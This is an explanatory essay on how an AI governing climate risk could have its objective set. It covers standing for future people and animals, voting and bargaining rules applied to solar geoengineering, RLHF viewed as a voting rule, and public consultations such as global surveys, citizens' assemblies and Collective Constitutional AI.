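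Even if future people have proxies, the size of future populations remains a problem. If one policy leads to 5 billion people in 2200 and another to 10 billion, and proxies get votes according to the number of people they represent, the number of votes depends on the policy they are voting on. Giving proxies a fixed number of seats avoids this, but they would still have to judge whether a larger population with less for each person is better or worse than a smaller one with more.

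*Defining the demos* holds that democracy is about people acting together, so only those who can act can be voters. On that view, the unborn need limits on what the living may do to them more than they need seats. The same may be true of Tuvaluans. For example, a rule could bar any policy with more than a 1% chance of making the tropics too hot to work in, though the living would still choose that threshold.

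### Animals and ecosystems

Climate policy can benefit people but harm other species. For example, a hydroelectric dam that replaces a coal plant may block the river to migrating fish. An objective that counts only human welfare will value the fish for what people would pay to eat them, catch them or know that they exist. To count the fish for their own sake, whoever sets the objective would have to give them standing directly.

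The case for counting nonhumans is strongest for animals that can suffer, because things can go well or badly for them whether or not humans care. Salmon can't tell us whether a dammed river is worse for them than warmer water, so a proxy would have to rely on biologists' evidence about what harms them. Giving each animal a vote would be absurd, because fish alone far outnumber people, and proxies for predators and prey would always be opposed. A minimum standard, such as a fish passage around every dam, is easier to write into an AI's objective.

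It is less clear what counts as the interest of a whole ecosystem. A forest that turns into grassland as the climate warms loses some species and gains others, and people disagree about whether that is damage or just change. New Zealand avoided part of this question by making the Whanganui River a legal person in 2017. Two guardians speak for it, one nominated by the Crown and the other by the Māori tribes with interests in the river. Those tribes regard the river as an ancestor, so for them it already had standing, and the law gave them a part in saying what it needs.

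## Combining billions of views into one policy

Even if everyone agreed on who should have a say, an AI governing climate risk would still need a way to turn billions of opinions into one policy. Solar geoengineering, which would cool the planet by reflecting sunlight, is an unusually clear example because everyone would have to live with the same decision about how much to cool it.

### How software could hold the temperature

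The method researchers discuss most is *stratospheric aerosol injection*. Aircraft would release sulphur dioxide high in the atmosphere, where it would form tiny droplets that reflect sunlight, as happens after a large volcanic eruption. The carbon dioxide would stay in the air, so the cooling would last only as long as the injections did. *Solar Geoengineering and Democracy* (Horton, Reynolds and colleagues, 2018) puts the direct cost at $5–50 billion a year, far less than cutting emissions would cost.

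Somebody would also have to decide where to inject aerosols. Lee et al., in *Expanding the geoengineering design space*, describe injection as a design problem rather than a yes-or-no decision, because injections at different places change temperature, rain and sea ice in different ways.

In 2017, Kravitz, MacMartin and colleagues, in *First Simulations of Designing Stratospheric Sulfate Aerosol Geoengineering*, let software run the injections in a detailed climate model. They gave it three targets to hold at their 2020 levels until 2099, while emissions followed the high path, RCP 8.5:

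- the average temperature of the whole planet
- the temperature difference between the northern and southern hemispheres
- the temperature difference between the equator and the poles

The software could vary the amount of sulphur dioxide released at four sites, at 15° and 30° north and south. It started from a forecast that the model would warm by about 0.06°C a year and that an aerosol layer with an optical depth of 1 (a measure of how much it dims sunlight) would cool it by about 5.3°C, so the plan was to add 0.011 of optical depth each year.

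Once a year the software compared the result with the targets and corrected the plan. The correction had two parts, one based on the latest miss and one on the sum of all misses so far. If the planet was 0.2°C too warm, the software added another 0.011 of optical depth. If it was still 0.2°C too warm a year later, the correction grew to 0.017. The software corrected misses whatever their cause, so it could hold the targets even where the forecast was wrong.

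In the model, the average temperature typically stayed within about 0.2°C of its target, and the two differences stayed even closer to theirs. In the last year, the software injected 51 million tonnes of sulphur dioxide, and the aerosol layer was more than twice as thick as the one Mount Pinatubo produced at its peak in 1991. But because the targets were yearly averages, summers ended up too cool and winters too warm. World rainfall also fell below its 2020 level. Kravitz and colleagues had not yet repeated the test in a second model.

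The software works toward three numerical targets that people set for it. Kravitz and colleagues call choosing the most important objectives "a task that we are not qualified to undertake". A country that had already lost harvests to heat by 2020 might want a cooler climate than that year's, so holding the climate at its 2020 state may not be a neutral choice.

### The mean and the median

Take just one target, the amount by which the AI should cool the planet, and suppose the world's people fall into three blocs:

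| Bloc | Cooling it wants | Share of people | Share of states |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 0.5°C | 40% | 15 of 100 |
| Middle | 1.0°C | 25% | 30 of 100 |
| High | 1.5°C | 35% | 55 of 100 |

The AI could take the mean, which is 0.4 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 1.0 + 0.35 × 1.5 = 0.975°C. This gives every person's answer the same weight, but it rewards lying. If the high bloc claims to want 3.0°C, the mean rises to 1.5°C, which is what the bloc really wanted.

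The other blocs could also misstate what they want. Suppose the AI accepts any answer from 0 to 3°C. The low bloc will then claim to want no cooling. So will the middle bloc, because the high bloc's answer of 3.0°C would otherwise pull the mean well above 1.0°C. The mean is now 1.05°C, and no bloc can do better by changing its answer. This is close to the result honest answers would have given, even though every bloc has answered falsely.

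The median is the middle answer when everyone's answers are ordered from least cooling to most. Here it is 1.0°C, and it stays there if the high bloc claims to want 3.0°C, because the same people are still on either side of it. Nobody can gain by lying, provided that each person likes a result less the further it is from their favourite. The median also wins every two-way vote against another option, beating 0.5°C with 60% of the vote and 1.5°C with 65%.

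The drawback of this protection is that the median ignores how strongly people feel. If the high bloc really needed 3.0°C to prevent mass deaths from heat, the median would still be 1.0°C. The median can also change abruptly. If enough people moved from the high bloc to the low one to raise the low bloc's share from 40% to 51%, the median would fall from 1.0°C to 0.5°C, while the mean would fall only to 0.865°C.

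Using the median also leaves open whose answers to rank. If each state has one vote, the median is 1.5°C, and the planet gets half a degree more cooling than the median person wants, even though neither the rule nor anyone's preference has changed.

### When one state could act alone

Aerosol injection is cheap enough that a single state might do it without asking anyone. Weitzman (2012), in *A Voting Architecture for the Governance of Free-Driver Externalities*, calls this a "free driver" problem. The state that wants the most cooling can set the temperature for the rest, whereas the worry with emissions cuts is the free rider, who lets others pay. Without an agreement, the three blocs would probably get 1.5°C.

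His remedy is a supermajority rule, which requires more than a simple majority before cooling goes ahead, because too much cooling and too little may not be equally harmful. Suppose that each tenth of a degree too much does a person twice as much harm as each tenth too little. Going from 0.5°C to 1.0°C would bring 60% of people closer to what they want and take 40% further away. The step would do more harm than good (40 × 2 = 80, against 60), so the best level is 0.5°C. A two-thirds rule would stop cooling there, because only 60% would vote to go further.

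In Weitzman's (2015) model, the right supermajority threshold produces the best result for everyone taken together, without anyone having to pay anyone else. Weitzman admits that this depends on very strong assumptions and calls the paper exploratory. Setting the threshold requires a value judgment, because somebody has to decide how much worse too much cooling is than too little. The starting point also matters. If the planet had already been cooled by 1.0°C and reducing the cooling also required a two-thirds vote, the 40% who wanted less cooling could never get it.

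A voting rule alone also doesn't stop a free driver. The state that wants 1.5°C has to accept the result, or other states have to be able to force it to comply.

### Three targets and no winner

With one target, people disagree only about how far to go. With the three targets in the simulation, they can disagree about the pattern of cooling too, and a majority winner may no longer exist. Suppose the AI offers these packages:

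| Package | Average cooling | Pattern |
|---|---|---|
| P | 0.5°C | Both hemispheres equally |
| Q | 1.0°C | More in the north |
| R | 1.5°C | Both hemispheres equally |

The low bloc ranks them P, Q, R, because it wants as little cooling as possible. The middle bloc, which is mostly northern, ranks them Q, R, P. The high bloc, which is mostly tropical, ranks them R, P, Q. It prefers P to Q, even though Q cools more, because uneven cooling can shift the rains its farmers depend on.

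In two-way votes, P beats Q by 75% to 25%, Q beats R by 65% to 35%, and R beats P by 60% to 40%. Whichever package the AI adopts, a majority would prefer another. Condorcet described this paradox in 1785.

The order of the votes then decides the result, so whoever sets the agenda can get any of the three. If P faces Q first and the winner faces R, R wins. If Q faces R first, P wins, and if P faces R first, Q wins.

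Holding a separate vote on each target doesn't reliably help, because the targets affect one another. Aircraft can add sulphur dioxide but can't remove it, so the software can't cool the poles without also cooling the planet as a whole. If voters chose a colder Arctic on one ballot and no change in the global average temperature on another, the software couldn't meet both targets.

### Arrow's theorem

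The American economist Kenneth Arrow proved in 1951 that this difficulty is not peculiar to majority voting. Suppose there are at least three options, and a method has to turn any set of individual rankings into one ranking for the group, without cycles. Arrow's theorem shows that no such method can meet all of these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one option to another, the group does too.
- The group's order of any two options depends only on how people rank those two.
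- No single person's preferences always prevail.

The Borda count, which gives points for each place in a ranking, breaks the second condition. With two points for first place and one for second, P gets 115 points for every 100 voters, R gets 95 and Q gets 90, so P wins. Suppose the low bloc then changes its ranking to P, R, Q. R rises to 135 points and beats P, although no one has changed which of the two they prefer.

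This also lets a bloc gain by lying. If P, R, Q was the low bloc's honest ranking all along, it could get P instead of R by pretending to like Q. In the 1970s, the philosopher Allan Gibbard and the economist Mark Satterthwaite proved that every rule sometimes rewards a false ranking unless it gives one person all the power. Their result applies when three or more options can win, people can rank them in any order, and chance plays no part.

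Arrow's theorem shows that no method meets every condition for every possible set of rankings, but some sets cause no trouble. When people disagree only about how much cooling they want, majority voting produces a consistent ranking with the median at the top. The theorem doesn't show that democracy is impossible or that all voting rules are equally bad, and it doesn't establish how often cycles occur. A rule that occasionally breaks the second condition may be acceptable to the people who live under it.

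The theorem does not support rule by experts, because five economists who rank P, Q and R differently can end up in the same cycle. A more intelligent machine cannot find a method that the proof rules out either, because the proof applies no matter who counts the rankings.

### Finding out what people want

Rankings leave out how much people care, and including this is one way around Arrow's theorem. If the low and high blocs care little about Q while the middle bloc cares a great deal, Q might be the best choice. Seth Baum points out that including strength of feeling makes measurement much harder, because the AI has to compare it between people. If the AI asks for scores from 0 to 10, people have a reason to give their favourite option 10 and every other option 0, the same kind of exaggeration that distorted the mean.

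Some people also refuse to trade off certain values against anything else. One person may hold that nobody should ever tamper with the sky, and another that nobody should ever let people die of heat when they could prevent it. Taken literally, both views have infinite weight, in opposite directions. An AI can cap the weight it gives each view, but then it misrepresents what both people believe.

Even one person's view can depend on how somebody asks for it. Baum cites a review of 41 studies of how people value the future, which found yearly discount rates ranging from −6% to infinity. At −6%, a loss next year matters more than the same loss today, while at an infinite rate it doesn't matter at all. Some of the spread came from what people were valuing, such as money or health, but much of it seemed to come from the method. A designer who picks the method may therefore also be picking how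 much weight the AI gives to losses in 2126.

Asking people what they want and watching what they do can also give opposite answers. Baum imagines an environmentalist who drives fast. She would say on a questionnaire that she wants to save fuel, but her driving suggests she wants to save time. Either could be taken as her true view, and a designer who chooses between them makes an ethical choice that asking the public was supposed to avoid.

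### What people would want if they knew more

Yudkowsky, an American writer on AI, proposed in 2004 that a very powerful AI should follow humanity's *coherent extrapolated volition*. The AI would work out what people would want if they could think as well as it can, and act on that.

This has some appeal for geoengineering, where many disagreements are partly about facts. A farmer might want 1.5°C of cooling because she expects it to bring back the rain. If she learned that it would probably reduce the rain, she might want 0.5°C.

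But careful thought doesn't always improve people's values. Baum's example is the philosopher David Benatar, who reasoned that having children is wrong, a conclusion that would end humanity if everyone acted on it. Designers would also have to decide how long the imagined people think and whether they do so alone or in groups, since groups can correct individual mistakes but also make new ones.

The farmer also would have no way to check the AI's claim that a wiser version of herself wanted 0.5°C. Better-informed people might still disagree, so the AI would need a rule for combining their extrapolated views. Giving real people the facts and time to discuss them before asking what they want is less ambitious, but they can at least object to what the AI concludes.

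### Bargaining instead of voting

The blocs could also bargain. In 1950 the mathematician John Nash proposed that a fair bargain is the one that maximizes the product of everyone's gains over what they would get without an agreement.

Suppose there is no cooling if the blocs fail to agree, and that a bloc's gain is how much closer the deal brings it to the level it wants. At 1.0°C, the low bloc is half a degree from the level it wants, the same as with no cooling, so its gain is zero and so is the product of the blocs' gains. Between 0.5 and 1.0°C, the low bloc gains 1 − *x* and each of the others gains *x*. The product, *x*²(1 − *x*), is largest at about 0.67°C.

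This protects the low bloc better than the median does. It also doesn't require comparing how strongly people feel, because multiplying one bloc's gains by ten multiplies every product by ten, so the best deal stays the same.

The weakness of bargaining is that the result depends on what happens if the blocs fail to agree. If the high bloc includes a state that can inject the aerosols alone, failure means 1.5°C. The high bloc then gains nothing from any other level and will refuse to move unless somebody pays or threatens it. Bargaining therefore gives influence to states that can act alone, much as the tariff club in RICE-N gave influence to large markets. The product used here also counts each bloc equally, regardless of how many people it contains. Weighted by population, the best deal is 0.6°C.

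### Training on human feedback is a voting rule

A developer might try to avoid these rules by training an AI on people's reactions. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, people say which of two answers they prefer. A second model, called a *reward model*, learns to predict those choices by giving each answer a score, and the developer trains the AI to produce high-scoring answers.

Training a reward model is also a way of counting votes. *AI Alignment From Social Choice Perspectives* (Halpern, Micha and colleagues, 2026) surveys work showing that, under idealised conditions, the standard kind of reward model ranks answers exactly as the Borda count does. Training adjusts the scores until each answer's predicted average rate of winning against other answers matches its real one. Because a higher score always means a higher predicted rate, the model ranks answers by how often they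 win on average, as the Borda count does.

If the three blocs compared P, Q and R in pairs, P would win 57.5% of its comparisons, R 47.5% and Q 45%. The reward model would put P first, and its scores would not show that a majority prefers R to P. Developers often replace people's individual choices with the majority's choice before training. This produces a different rule, Copeland's rule, which ranks options by the number of two-way contests they win. P, Q and R win one each, so they tie.

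The Borda count favours options that most people find acceptable. Suppose 60 of 100 people rank three plans A, B, C and the other 40 rank them B, C, A. With two points for each first place and one for each second, B beats A by 140 points to 120, although a majority likes A best. Many people would call that a good compromise, but critics say the method rewards blandness. Choosing to use it is a political decision, and An and Du (2026) note in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers can make that decision while trying to stay neutral.

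Near-copies can change the winner too. Suppose somebody adds a package almost identical to R, and everyone ranks it just below R. R now wins 65% of its comparisons and P about 52%, so R takes first place. Halpern and colleagues explain that this is a particular danger with language models, which can produce many versions of the same answer. A climate AI that drafted 20 variants of one plan could improve that plan's chances even if nobody changed their opinion.

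The last stage of training also requires choosing how far the AI may move from its original behavior. Suppose it started out proposing R nine times as often as P, and P's score is 0.4 higher. With a weak push towards high scores (a strength of 1 in the standard formula), it still proposes R six times as often, but with a strength of 10, it proposes P six times as often as R.

Another method, Nash learning from human feedback, works directly from the pairwise preferences instead of reducing them to one score. When preferences form a cycle, the ideal result is a lottery, which for these blocs would give P a 30% chance, Q 20% and R 50%. That may suit a chatbot, which can answer millions of people differently, but everyone would have to live with the one option drawn for the stratosphere.

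The match with the Borda count is exact only if the developer knows everyone's preferences and the reward model can give any answer any score. In practice, developers have a few comparisons from a small group of people and have to guess the rest. That makes it harder to say which voting rule they are using and gives the public even less reason to accept the result. Kevin Baum and Slavkovik (2025), in *Aggregation Problems in Machine Ethics and AI Alignment*, argue more generally that combining people's views can't replace moral choices and only moves them elsewhere, often where they are harder to see.

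### Manipulating what society wants

By this point, the same three blocs with the same honest wishes have produced several answers:

| Rule | Cooling |
|---|---|
| Two-thirds of people must support each increase | 0.5°C |
| Nash bargain, starting from no cooling | 0.67°C |
| Mean of people's wishes | 0.975°C |
| Median person | 1.0°C |
| Median state | 1.5°C |

Because each rule has a respectable defence, designers could work out which one gives the result they want and then defend it on principle, as Seth Baum warns in *Manipulating Aggregate Societal Values to Bias AI Social Choice Ethics* (2024). For example, a designer who wanted a 1.5°C target could choose a rule that produces it and justify that rule by appealing to the equality of states.

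Cruder ways to manipulate the result include giving a say only to allies, asking loaded questions, and drawing voting districts to suit one side. People will probably support aerosols more if asked about "protecting children from deadly heat" than if asked about "spraying sulphur into the sky". Outsiders might also hack the system or trick its engineers.

People can also change the society that the AI measures instead of changing the rules. In Baum's most extreme example, one country builds a powerful AI that will follow the values of everyone alive, while another country builds weapons. The second country kills everyone in the first, and the AI then follows the killers' values. Baum adds that genocide has already had a similar effect by reducing the number of Indigenous people, who tend to place more value on nature and future generations. An AI that gives each living person one vote would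 give those values less weight than they would have had without the genocide.

Some attempts to change people's values are acceptable. A teacher who explains the non-identity problem may change how her students vote on climate policy, and most people would call that education. Designers therefore need a standard for telling good influence from bad. Baum argues that this standard can't come from society's combined values, because the influence has already changed them. The rules for counting votes aren't enough either. If only the living have a say, killing opponents breaks none of those rules, so the objection has to come from a law or a moral view that doesn't depend on the count.

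This seems right, and it weakens the hope that an AI could be neutral by following whatever people want. Asking people is still worthwhile, because a designer who forbids killing, bribery and loaded questions imposes far fewer values on the world than one who chooses the global temperature without asking anyone.

### Would geoengineering be compatible with democracy?

Some scholars think the choice of voting rule doesn't matter, because no democracy could control solar geoengineering. In *Why solar radiation management geoengineering and democracy won't mix*, Szerszynski, Kearnes and colleagues (2013) build on the American political theorist Langdon Winner's idea that some technologies suit only certain kinds of politics. An atomic bomb, for example, needs secrecy and a strict chain of command. Szerszynski and colleagues think aerosol injection would also need central control by a closed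 circle of experts, with little room for dissent.

Horton and colleagues reply that nobody can predict a technology's politics from its design. Horton managed geoengineering programmes at Harvard, so they should not count as neutral observers, but they argue only that democratic control is possible and expressly do not say that it is likely.

One dispute is about blame. Szerszynski and colleagues expect people to blame the aerosols for every unusual flood or drought after injections begin. Nobody could settle such claims for certain, because nobody could know what the weather would have been without the injections. Horton and colleagues answer that scientists can increasingly estimate how far warming raised the odds of a particular event, and could do the same for aerosols. A fund could also pay victims without proof of the cause, but governments would still have to agree on who pays into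 it, which they have found hard with the existing fund for loss and damage.

The critics also object that nobody could opt out. Horton and colleagues reply that democracies don't normally let people opt out of policies. A pollution law would be useless if a factory owner could ignore it. This is a good answer for most laws, but Horton and colleagues support it with Rousseau's view that people consent to a state's laws by living in its territory. That view works much less well for a planet that nobody can leave.

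Consent may also become outdated if a policy's purpose changes. People might agree to a little cooling for a few decades, only for a later government to want to cancel all warming or use the aerosols for military ends. Horton and colleagues point out that such changes are common, as when the international whaling agreement began as a way to manage whaling and became a way to end it. They argue that democracies can cope with this because no policy is permanently ruled out.

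Aerosol injection fits that description badly. By 2099 the software in the simulation was offsetting more than 4.5°C of warming. If a new majority voted to stop at once, the droplets would fall out within a few years and most of that warming would occur within a decade or two. In practice, a later generation could only choose between continuing the programme and winding it down very slowly.

Horton and colleagues have the better argument on expertise. Democracies already use experts in several ways. In the United States, independent commissions have recommended which military bases to close, and Congress has decided. Environmental agencies set pollution limits themselves, but politicians appoint their leaders and can dismiss them. Constitutional courts have even more independence. The temperature software could fit either of the first two arrangements fairly easily, because its list of three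 targets is short enough for a parliament to debate and change.

The two sides also disagree about commercial influence. Szerszynski and colleagues expect patents and contracts to shape the research, and recall that the British project SPICE abandoned an equipment test partly because of a patent application involving a team member. Horton and colleagues think there is less profit in aerosols than in other responses to climate change. They worry more that fossil fuel companies will use the prospect of cheap cooling to argue against emissions cuts.

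No state is known to have tried aerosol injection on a scale that would measurably cool the planet, and even small experiments have met resistance. Harvard researchers cancelled a planned balloon experiment in 2024 after years of objections, including from the Sámi, the Indigenous people of northern Scandinavia. That same year, governments at the UN Environment Assembly failed to agree even on a group of experts to study the subject. Research still attracted money in 2025, when a British government agency funded work that included small outdoor tests, and Stardust, a private company developing its own reflective particles, raised $60 million.

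Some places have tried to opt out of solar geoengineering. Mexico announced a ban on experiments in 2023, after an American start-up released balloons there without permission, and Tennessee and Florida have since passed their own bans. These bans can prevent local releases, but they can't block the effects of aerosols released elsewhere.

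## Asking the public: surveys, assemblies and experiments with AI rules

The cooling example assumed that the AI already knew what the three blocs wanted. In practice, someone has to ask. Organizers have surveyed tens of thousands of people by phone, brought a hundred people together online for weeks, and invited the public to help write rules for chatbots. None of these exercises was designed to set the objective of a climate-governing AI, but they show what kinds of answers each method produces and what the people in charge did with them.

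### Two surveys of the world

Between September 2023 and May 2024, callers working for the UN Development Programme (UNDP) asked more than 73,000 people 15 questions about climate change. The respondents lived in 77 countries that hold 87% of the world's population. UNDP's *80 percent of people globally want stronger climate action by governments* (2024) reports that 80% wanted their country to do more and 72% wanted a quick move away from fossil fuels. Even in the United States and Russia, 66% wanted stronger action. *Peoples' Climate Vote 2024* (Flynn, Tovar Jardon and colleagues, 2024) found higher support in the poorest countries, at 89%, than in the G20 group of large economies, at 76%.

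A second survey, part of the Gallup World Poll of 2021 and 2022, asked 129,902 people in 125 countries whether they would give 1% of their household income every month to fight global warming, and 69% said yes. The share was 78% in the poorest fifth of countries and 62% in the richest fifth. Respondents didn't have to pay anything, but in a separate American test, people who said yes gave 43% more to a climate charity than people who didn't.

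The Gallup interviewers also asked people to guess how many of their compatriots would pay. The average guess was 43 in 100, which is 26 points too low. This is a good reason to ask people directly, because a government or an AI that relied on these guesses would badly underestimate support.

The exact percentages deserve less trust than the majorities. UNDP's *How the Vote Works* gives a response rate of 6.8%. Analysts at the University of Oxford weighted the answers by age, gender and education, but that can't correct for people who care about the climate being more willing to answer questions about it. If 7.5% of those who want stronger action agreed to an interview, and only 5% of everyone else, the response rate would be 6.8% and a survey result of 80% would mean a true figure of about 73%. The margin of error that UNDP quotes, at most 3 points for most countries, covers only random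 sampling error.

UNDP wanted governments to use the results in their next climate plans, but governments still made every decision. Two years after 72% of respondents had asked for a quick move away from fossil fuels, the last draft text in Antalya did not mention fossil fuels.

### Why a poll can't set a value parameter

Answers to "Should your country do more?" show which direction people favor, but an AI also needs to know how much more they want. Nordhaus has long argued for a higher carbon price than most governments charge, so he and Stern could both have said yes to UNDP's callers, even though Stern's figures value the same future damage more than 50 times as highly as Nordhaus's. UNDP's *The World’s Largest Standalone Survey on Climate Change* found that 79% of respondents wanted rich countries to give poorer ones more help, but not whether they wanted a tenth more or ten times as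 much.

The Gallup question gives only one amount, 1% of income. If 69% of people would pay that, the median person would pay at least 1%, but might be unwilling to pay more or might be willing to pay 5%.

The question also contains a moral assumption. One per cent is $20 a year to someone living on $2,000 and $500 to someone living on $50,000. Those sacrifices are equal only if η is 1, where η measures how quickly extra money loses value as people get richer. If η is 2, the poorer person gives up 25 times as much welfare. So no one can use the survey to work out what η should be, because people need some view of η to judge whether the question treats them fairly.

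Interviewers could measure people's values more closely by asking them to choose between outcomes. Someone who would protect the south bank of the river town thinks that sparing one person from displacement is worth more than $20,000. An interviewer could narrow that figure down by changing the number of houses and residents and asking again. But answers vary widely with the wording, as the studies of discount rates from −6% to infinity showed. People also need time to understand such choices, which citizens' assemblies try to give them.

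### The Global Assembly of 2021

A citizens' assembly brings together people chosen by lottery, who hear evidence, discuss it and make recommendations. The Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis, which civil society groups organised in 2021, was the first for the whole world. Its 100 members spent 68 hours over 11 weeks considering how humanity could address the crisis "in a fair and effective way".

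*Global Assembly on the Climate and Ecological Crisis* (Curato, Chalaye and colleagues, 2023) describes how the assembly chose its 100 members by lottery. A computer first drew 100 points on a world map, with densely populated places more likely to be chosen. China and India got 18 points each, the United States got five, and the rest fell in 46 other countries. Local organisations near the points recruited 675 candidates, and a second draw picked one member per point so that the group matched the world's population in gender, age, education and attitudes to climate change. About a third of the members had never gone to school or had left before they were 12.

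Locations were drawn at random from a map, but recruiters often didn't choose people at random within them. The rules required at least two degrees of separation between a recruiter and a candidate. During the pandemic many recruiters couldn't knock on doors, and one in Latin America thought it too dangerous to approach strangers in the street, so some invited friends or relatives of friends. In authoritarian countries, recruiters found it hard to approach strangers about a political event.

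The lottery also missed Haiti and the Pacific islands. With 100 seats for about 8 billion people, each seat represents some 80 million, and an assembly would need about 820,000 members to include, on average, one person from Tuvalu. A fair lottery is therefore a poor way to hear from small groups with a great deal at stake.

Curato and colleagues found that what members said varied less than their backgrounds did. Members mostly talked about clean technology, better regulation and the duties of rich countries. They said little about adapting to a warmer climate, hardly questioned economic growth and never denied climate change, although 32% had told recruiters that they did not consider it a global crisis. The evidence may have changed those members' minds, or they may have kept quiet. Many members saw the facilitators as teachers and the assembly as a class, and because the expert talks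 were recorded, they had little chance to question the experts. The experts who chose the evidence had also decided to focus on what could be done within five years. The same problem would be worse in an assembly on the discount rate, because if the briefing presented 1% to 3% as the reasonable range, members would probably choose a rate within it.

*Global Assembly demands climate action* (2021) reports that the members' declaration called on governments and people to cut emissions drastically and hold warming to 1.5°C. Another clause, in Global Assembly's *People’s Declaration for the Sustainable Future of Planet Earth* (2021), calls for a fair energy transition that supports poorer countries and people "through a gradual change". Both aims are reasonable, but drastic cuts and gradual change are in tension, and the clause does not say how much of one to give up for the other. Nobody asked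 the members for a value parameter, and their 68 hours of discussion did not produce one.

### Why negotiators could ignore it

Few countries cited the Global Assembly's declaration in the negotiations at COP26 in Glasgow. *Analysing the Global Assembly's influence* (Conway-Lamb, Chalaye and colleagues, 2025) found that neither the conference nor any government formally endorsed the assembly's recommendations. UN Secretary-General António Guterres, the summit's president and Scotland's first minister praised the assembly, but their praise did not commit them to any action.

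Timing was part of the problem. The members presented an interim text on 1 November 2021, as the summit was opening, but governments had settled their positions long before. The members approved the final version on 18 December, after the summit had ended.

The organisers had also chosen not to seek a formal endorsement from the UN climate body, because they feared that powerful governments would take over the agenda. They debated whether to steer members towards coal and fossil fuels, which they expected to be a major topic in Glasgow, but decided not to. That protected the members' freedom, but it also produced a text that negotiators found easy to ignore. Before the discussions began, about 70% of members expected the assembly to make at least a considerable difference, but after the summit little more than half did.

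Conway-Lamb and colleagues think a future assembly needs links that let officials and members influence each other without either side controlling the other. This sounds sensible, but one assembly with weak links is not enough to show that better links would have worked. Conway-Lamb and colleagues also belong to the team that wrote the 2023 evaluation, and that team's lead researcher chaired one of the assembly's advisory committees, so the two studies are not independent. Their findings are unflattering, though, so favouritism is unlikely to explain them.

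### A second assembly, for COP31

The successor began with closer links to a government. Democracy Without Borders' *Global Citizens' Assembly for People and Planet* reported a plan for a 300-member assembly, which Brazil, the host of COP30 in 2025, would place "at the heart" of the summit. The assembly that met was smaller and began two months after COP30 ended. According to Mehr Demokratie's *Climate and food from a global perspective*, 105 people met online in 14 three-hour sessions from 17 January to 14 March 2026 and drew up recommendations on food and climate.

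The organisers aimed the recommendations at COP31 instead. Both cover decisions failed there, so the summit produced no overall political text for the recommendations to influence.

Brazil's more lasting contribution may be the Citizens' Track, a channel meant to bring ordinary people's views into the UN process. A press release, *COP30 Presidency launches Citizens' Track to bring people's voices into climate decision-making*, promised more than 100,000 participants in 30 countries in the first cycle and set a goal of a million by 2028. These targets cover only participation, and meeting them would not require any government to change its climate plan.

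### A scale for transferred power

Counting participants says little about influence, so Ovadya, Redman and colleagues (2025), in *Democratic AI is Possible*, propose a scale of "Democracy Levels". It measures how much of a decision an authority, such as a company or regulator, has handed to a democratic process. Applied to the discount rate in a climate-governing AI, the levels would look like this:

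| Level | Who decides the discount rate |
|---|---|
| L0 | The authority decides alone |
| L1 | An assembly recommends a rate, and the authority does what it likes with the advice |
| L2 | The assembly sets a rate, which the authority can change or veto only by a procedure or criteria fixed beforehand |
| L3 | The assembly's rate is binding if it is feasible |
| L4 | As L3, and a new assembly meets automatically when a set condition arises, such as an update to the AI |
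| L5 | Democratic bodies also decide when and how such assemblies take place |

Ovadya and colleagues warn that binding an authority to the output of a badly run process can do harm, so a higher level is not always better. They list qualities to check first, including whether participants are representative, well informed and hard to manipulate. Given its recruiting and translation problems, the 2021 assembly would have been a weak basis for an L3 decision about the world's climate.

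They leave open which decisions belong at which level, but they think the moral case for giving up power is strongest when a decision harms or benefits outsiders who can't reasonably opt out, and the effects are large enough to justify the effort of consulting them. An AI governing climate risk would meet all three conditions more fully than any chatbot does.

### Public rules for chatbots

AI companies have already asked the public how their systems should behave. In 2023 Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, and the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit organisation, ran an exercise called Collective Constitutional AI. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be roughly representative of the country, proposed rules for a chatbot and voted on one another's proposals on Polis, an online platform. They submitted 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

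Anthropic removed duplicates, reworded the popular statements as principles and trained a research model on them. About half of the ideas matched the company's own list of principles. The public's version put more weight on objectivity and on serving people with disabilities. The model trained on it showed less social bias in tests than one trained on Anthropic's list, and the two scored similarly in language and mathematics. Ovadya and colleagues report that Anthropic later used one clause to train a model it released. They call the exercise "arguably" L1, because Anthropic chose what to keep, and say it could have been L2 if the company had set its criteria in advance for accepting and rejecting principles.

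The exercise favoured statements that had support across different groups of voters. This suits rules for how a chatbot should treat people. For a climate objective, it would tend to drop both "all generations count equally" and "people alive now come first", leaving the system without the number it needs for how much weight to give future generations.

OpenAI tried something similar in 2025, called "collective alignment". More than 1,000 people from a range of countries judged possible answers to contentious questions, and the company compared their judgements with its Model Spec, the document that sets out how its models should behave. The judgements mostly matched the Spec. Where they differed, OpenAI adopted some changes and declined or postponed others. This exercise is also L1, since its participants came from more of the world but had no more power.

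Meta, the owner of Facebook, has gone further in one respect, because its Oversight Board makes binding decisions about individual posts. Ovadya and colleagues place this at L4, but the board wasn't designed to represent the public. Meta's Community Forums on AI are meant to be representative, but they only advise.

### The Habermas Machine

Discussion takes time and skilled mediators, and researchers at Google DeepMind wondered whether a language model could do some of the mediating. Michael Henry Tessler and colleagues described their system in *Science* in 2024. They named it the Habermas Machine after the German philosopher Jürgen Habermas, who held that people can reach agreement by exchanging reasons on fair terms.

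Each member of a small group privately writes an opinion on a question, such as whether Britain should lower the voting age to 16. The model drafts several statements meant to express the group's common ground. A second model predicts how each member would rank the drafts, and a voting rule combines the predicted rankings to choose one. Members then criticise the chosen draft, and the system produces a revised statement from their comments.

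More than 5,000 people in Britain took part in the experiments. When a human mediator and the machine each wrote a statement for the same group, participants preferred the machine's 56% of the time. Agreement within groups rose by about 8 percentage points. Revised statements included the minority's criticisms instead of simply repeating the majority view. The researchers repeated the exercise with about 200 people chosen to resemble the British population, and groups again became less divided.

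A 56% preference is a modest lead. The human mediators were ordinary participants assigned to the role, so the result doesn't show that the machine does better than professionals. Participants never talked to one another, so they may have missed what people gain from having to answer a stranger face to face. The system also doesn't check facts. If all five members of a group wrongly believe that aerosol injection would remove carbon dioxide from the air, it could write a clear and popular statement that repeats the error.

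Another danger for climate policy is that a model looking for wording everyone can accept will settle on something vague. "Governments should cut emissions quickly while protecting those who can least afford it" would please nearly everybody but would not specify whether an AI should set η to 1 or 2. The model might be more useful if it had to state precisely where the members still disagree.

Set side by side, the exercises transferred very little power. Ovadya and colleagues graded only Anthropic's and Meta's, and the other grades here apply their definitions:

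| Exercise | Who took part | Who kept the final decision | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| UNDP and Gallup surveys | About 200,000 people, by interview | Governments | L1 at most |
| Global Assembly, 2021 | 100 people from 49 countries | Governments | L0, since no authority had asked for its advice |
| Food and climate assembly, 2026 | 105 people from about 60 countries | Governments | L1 at most |
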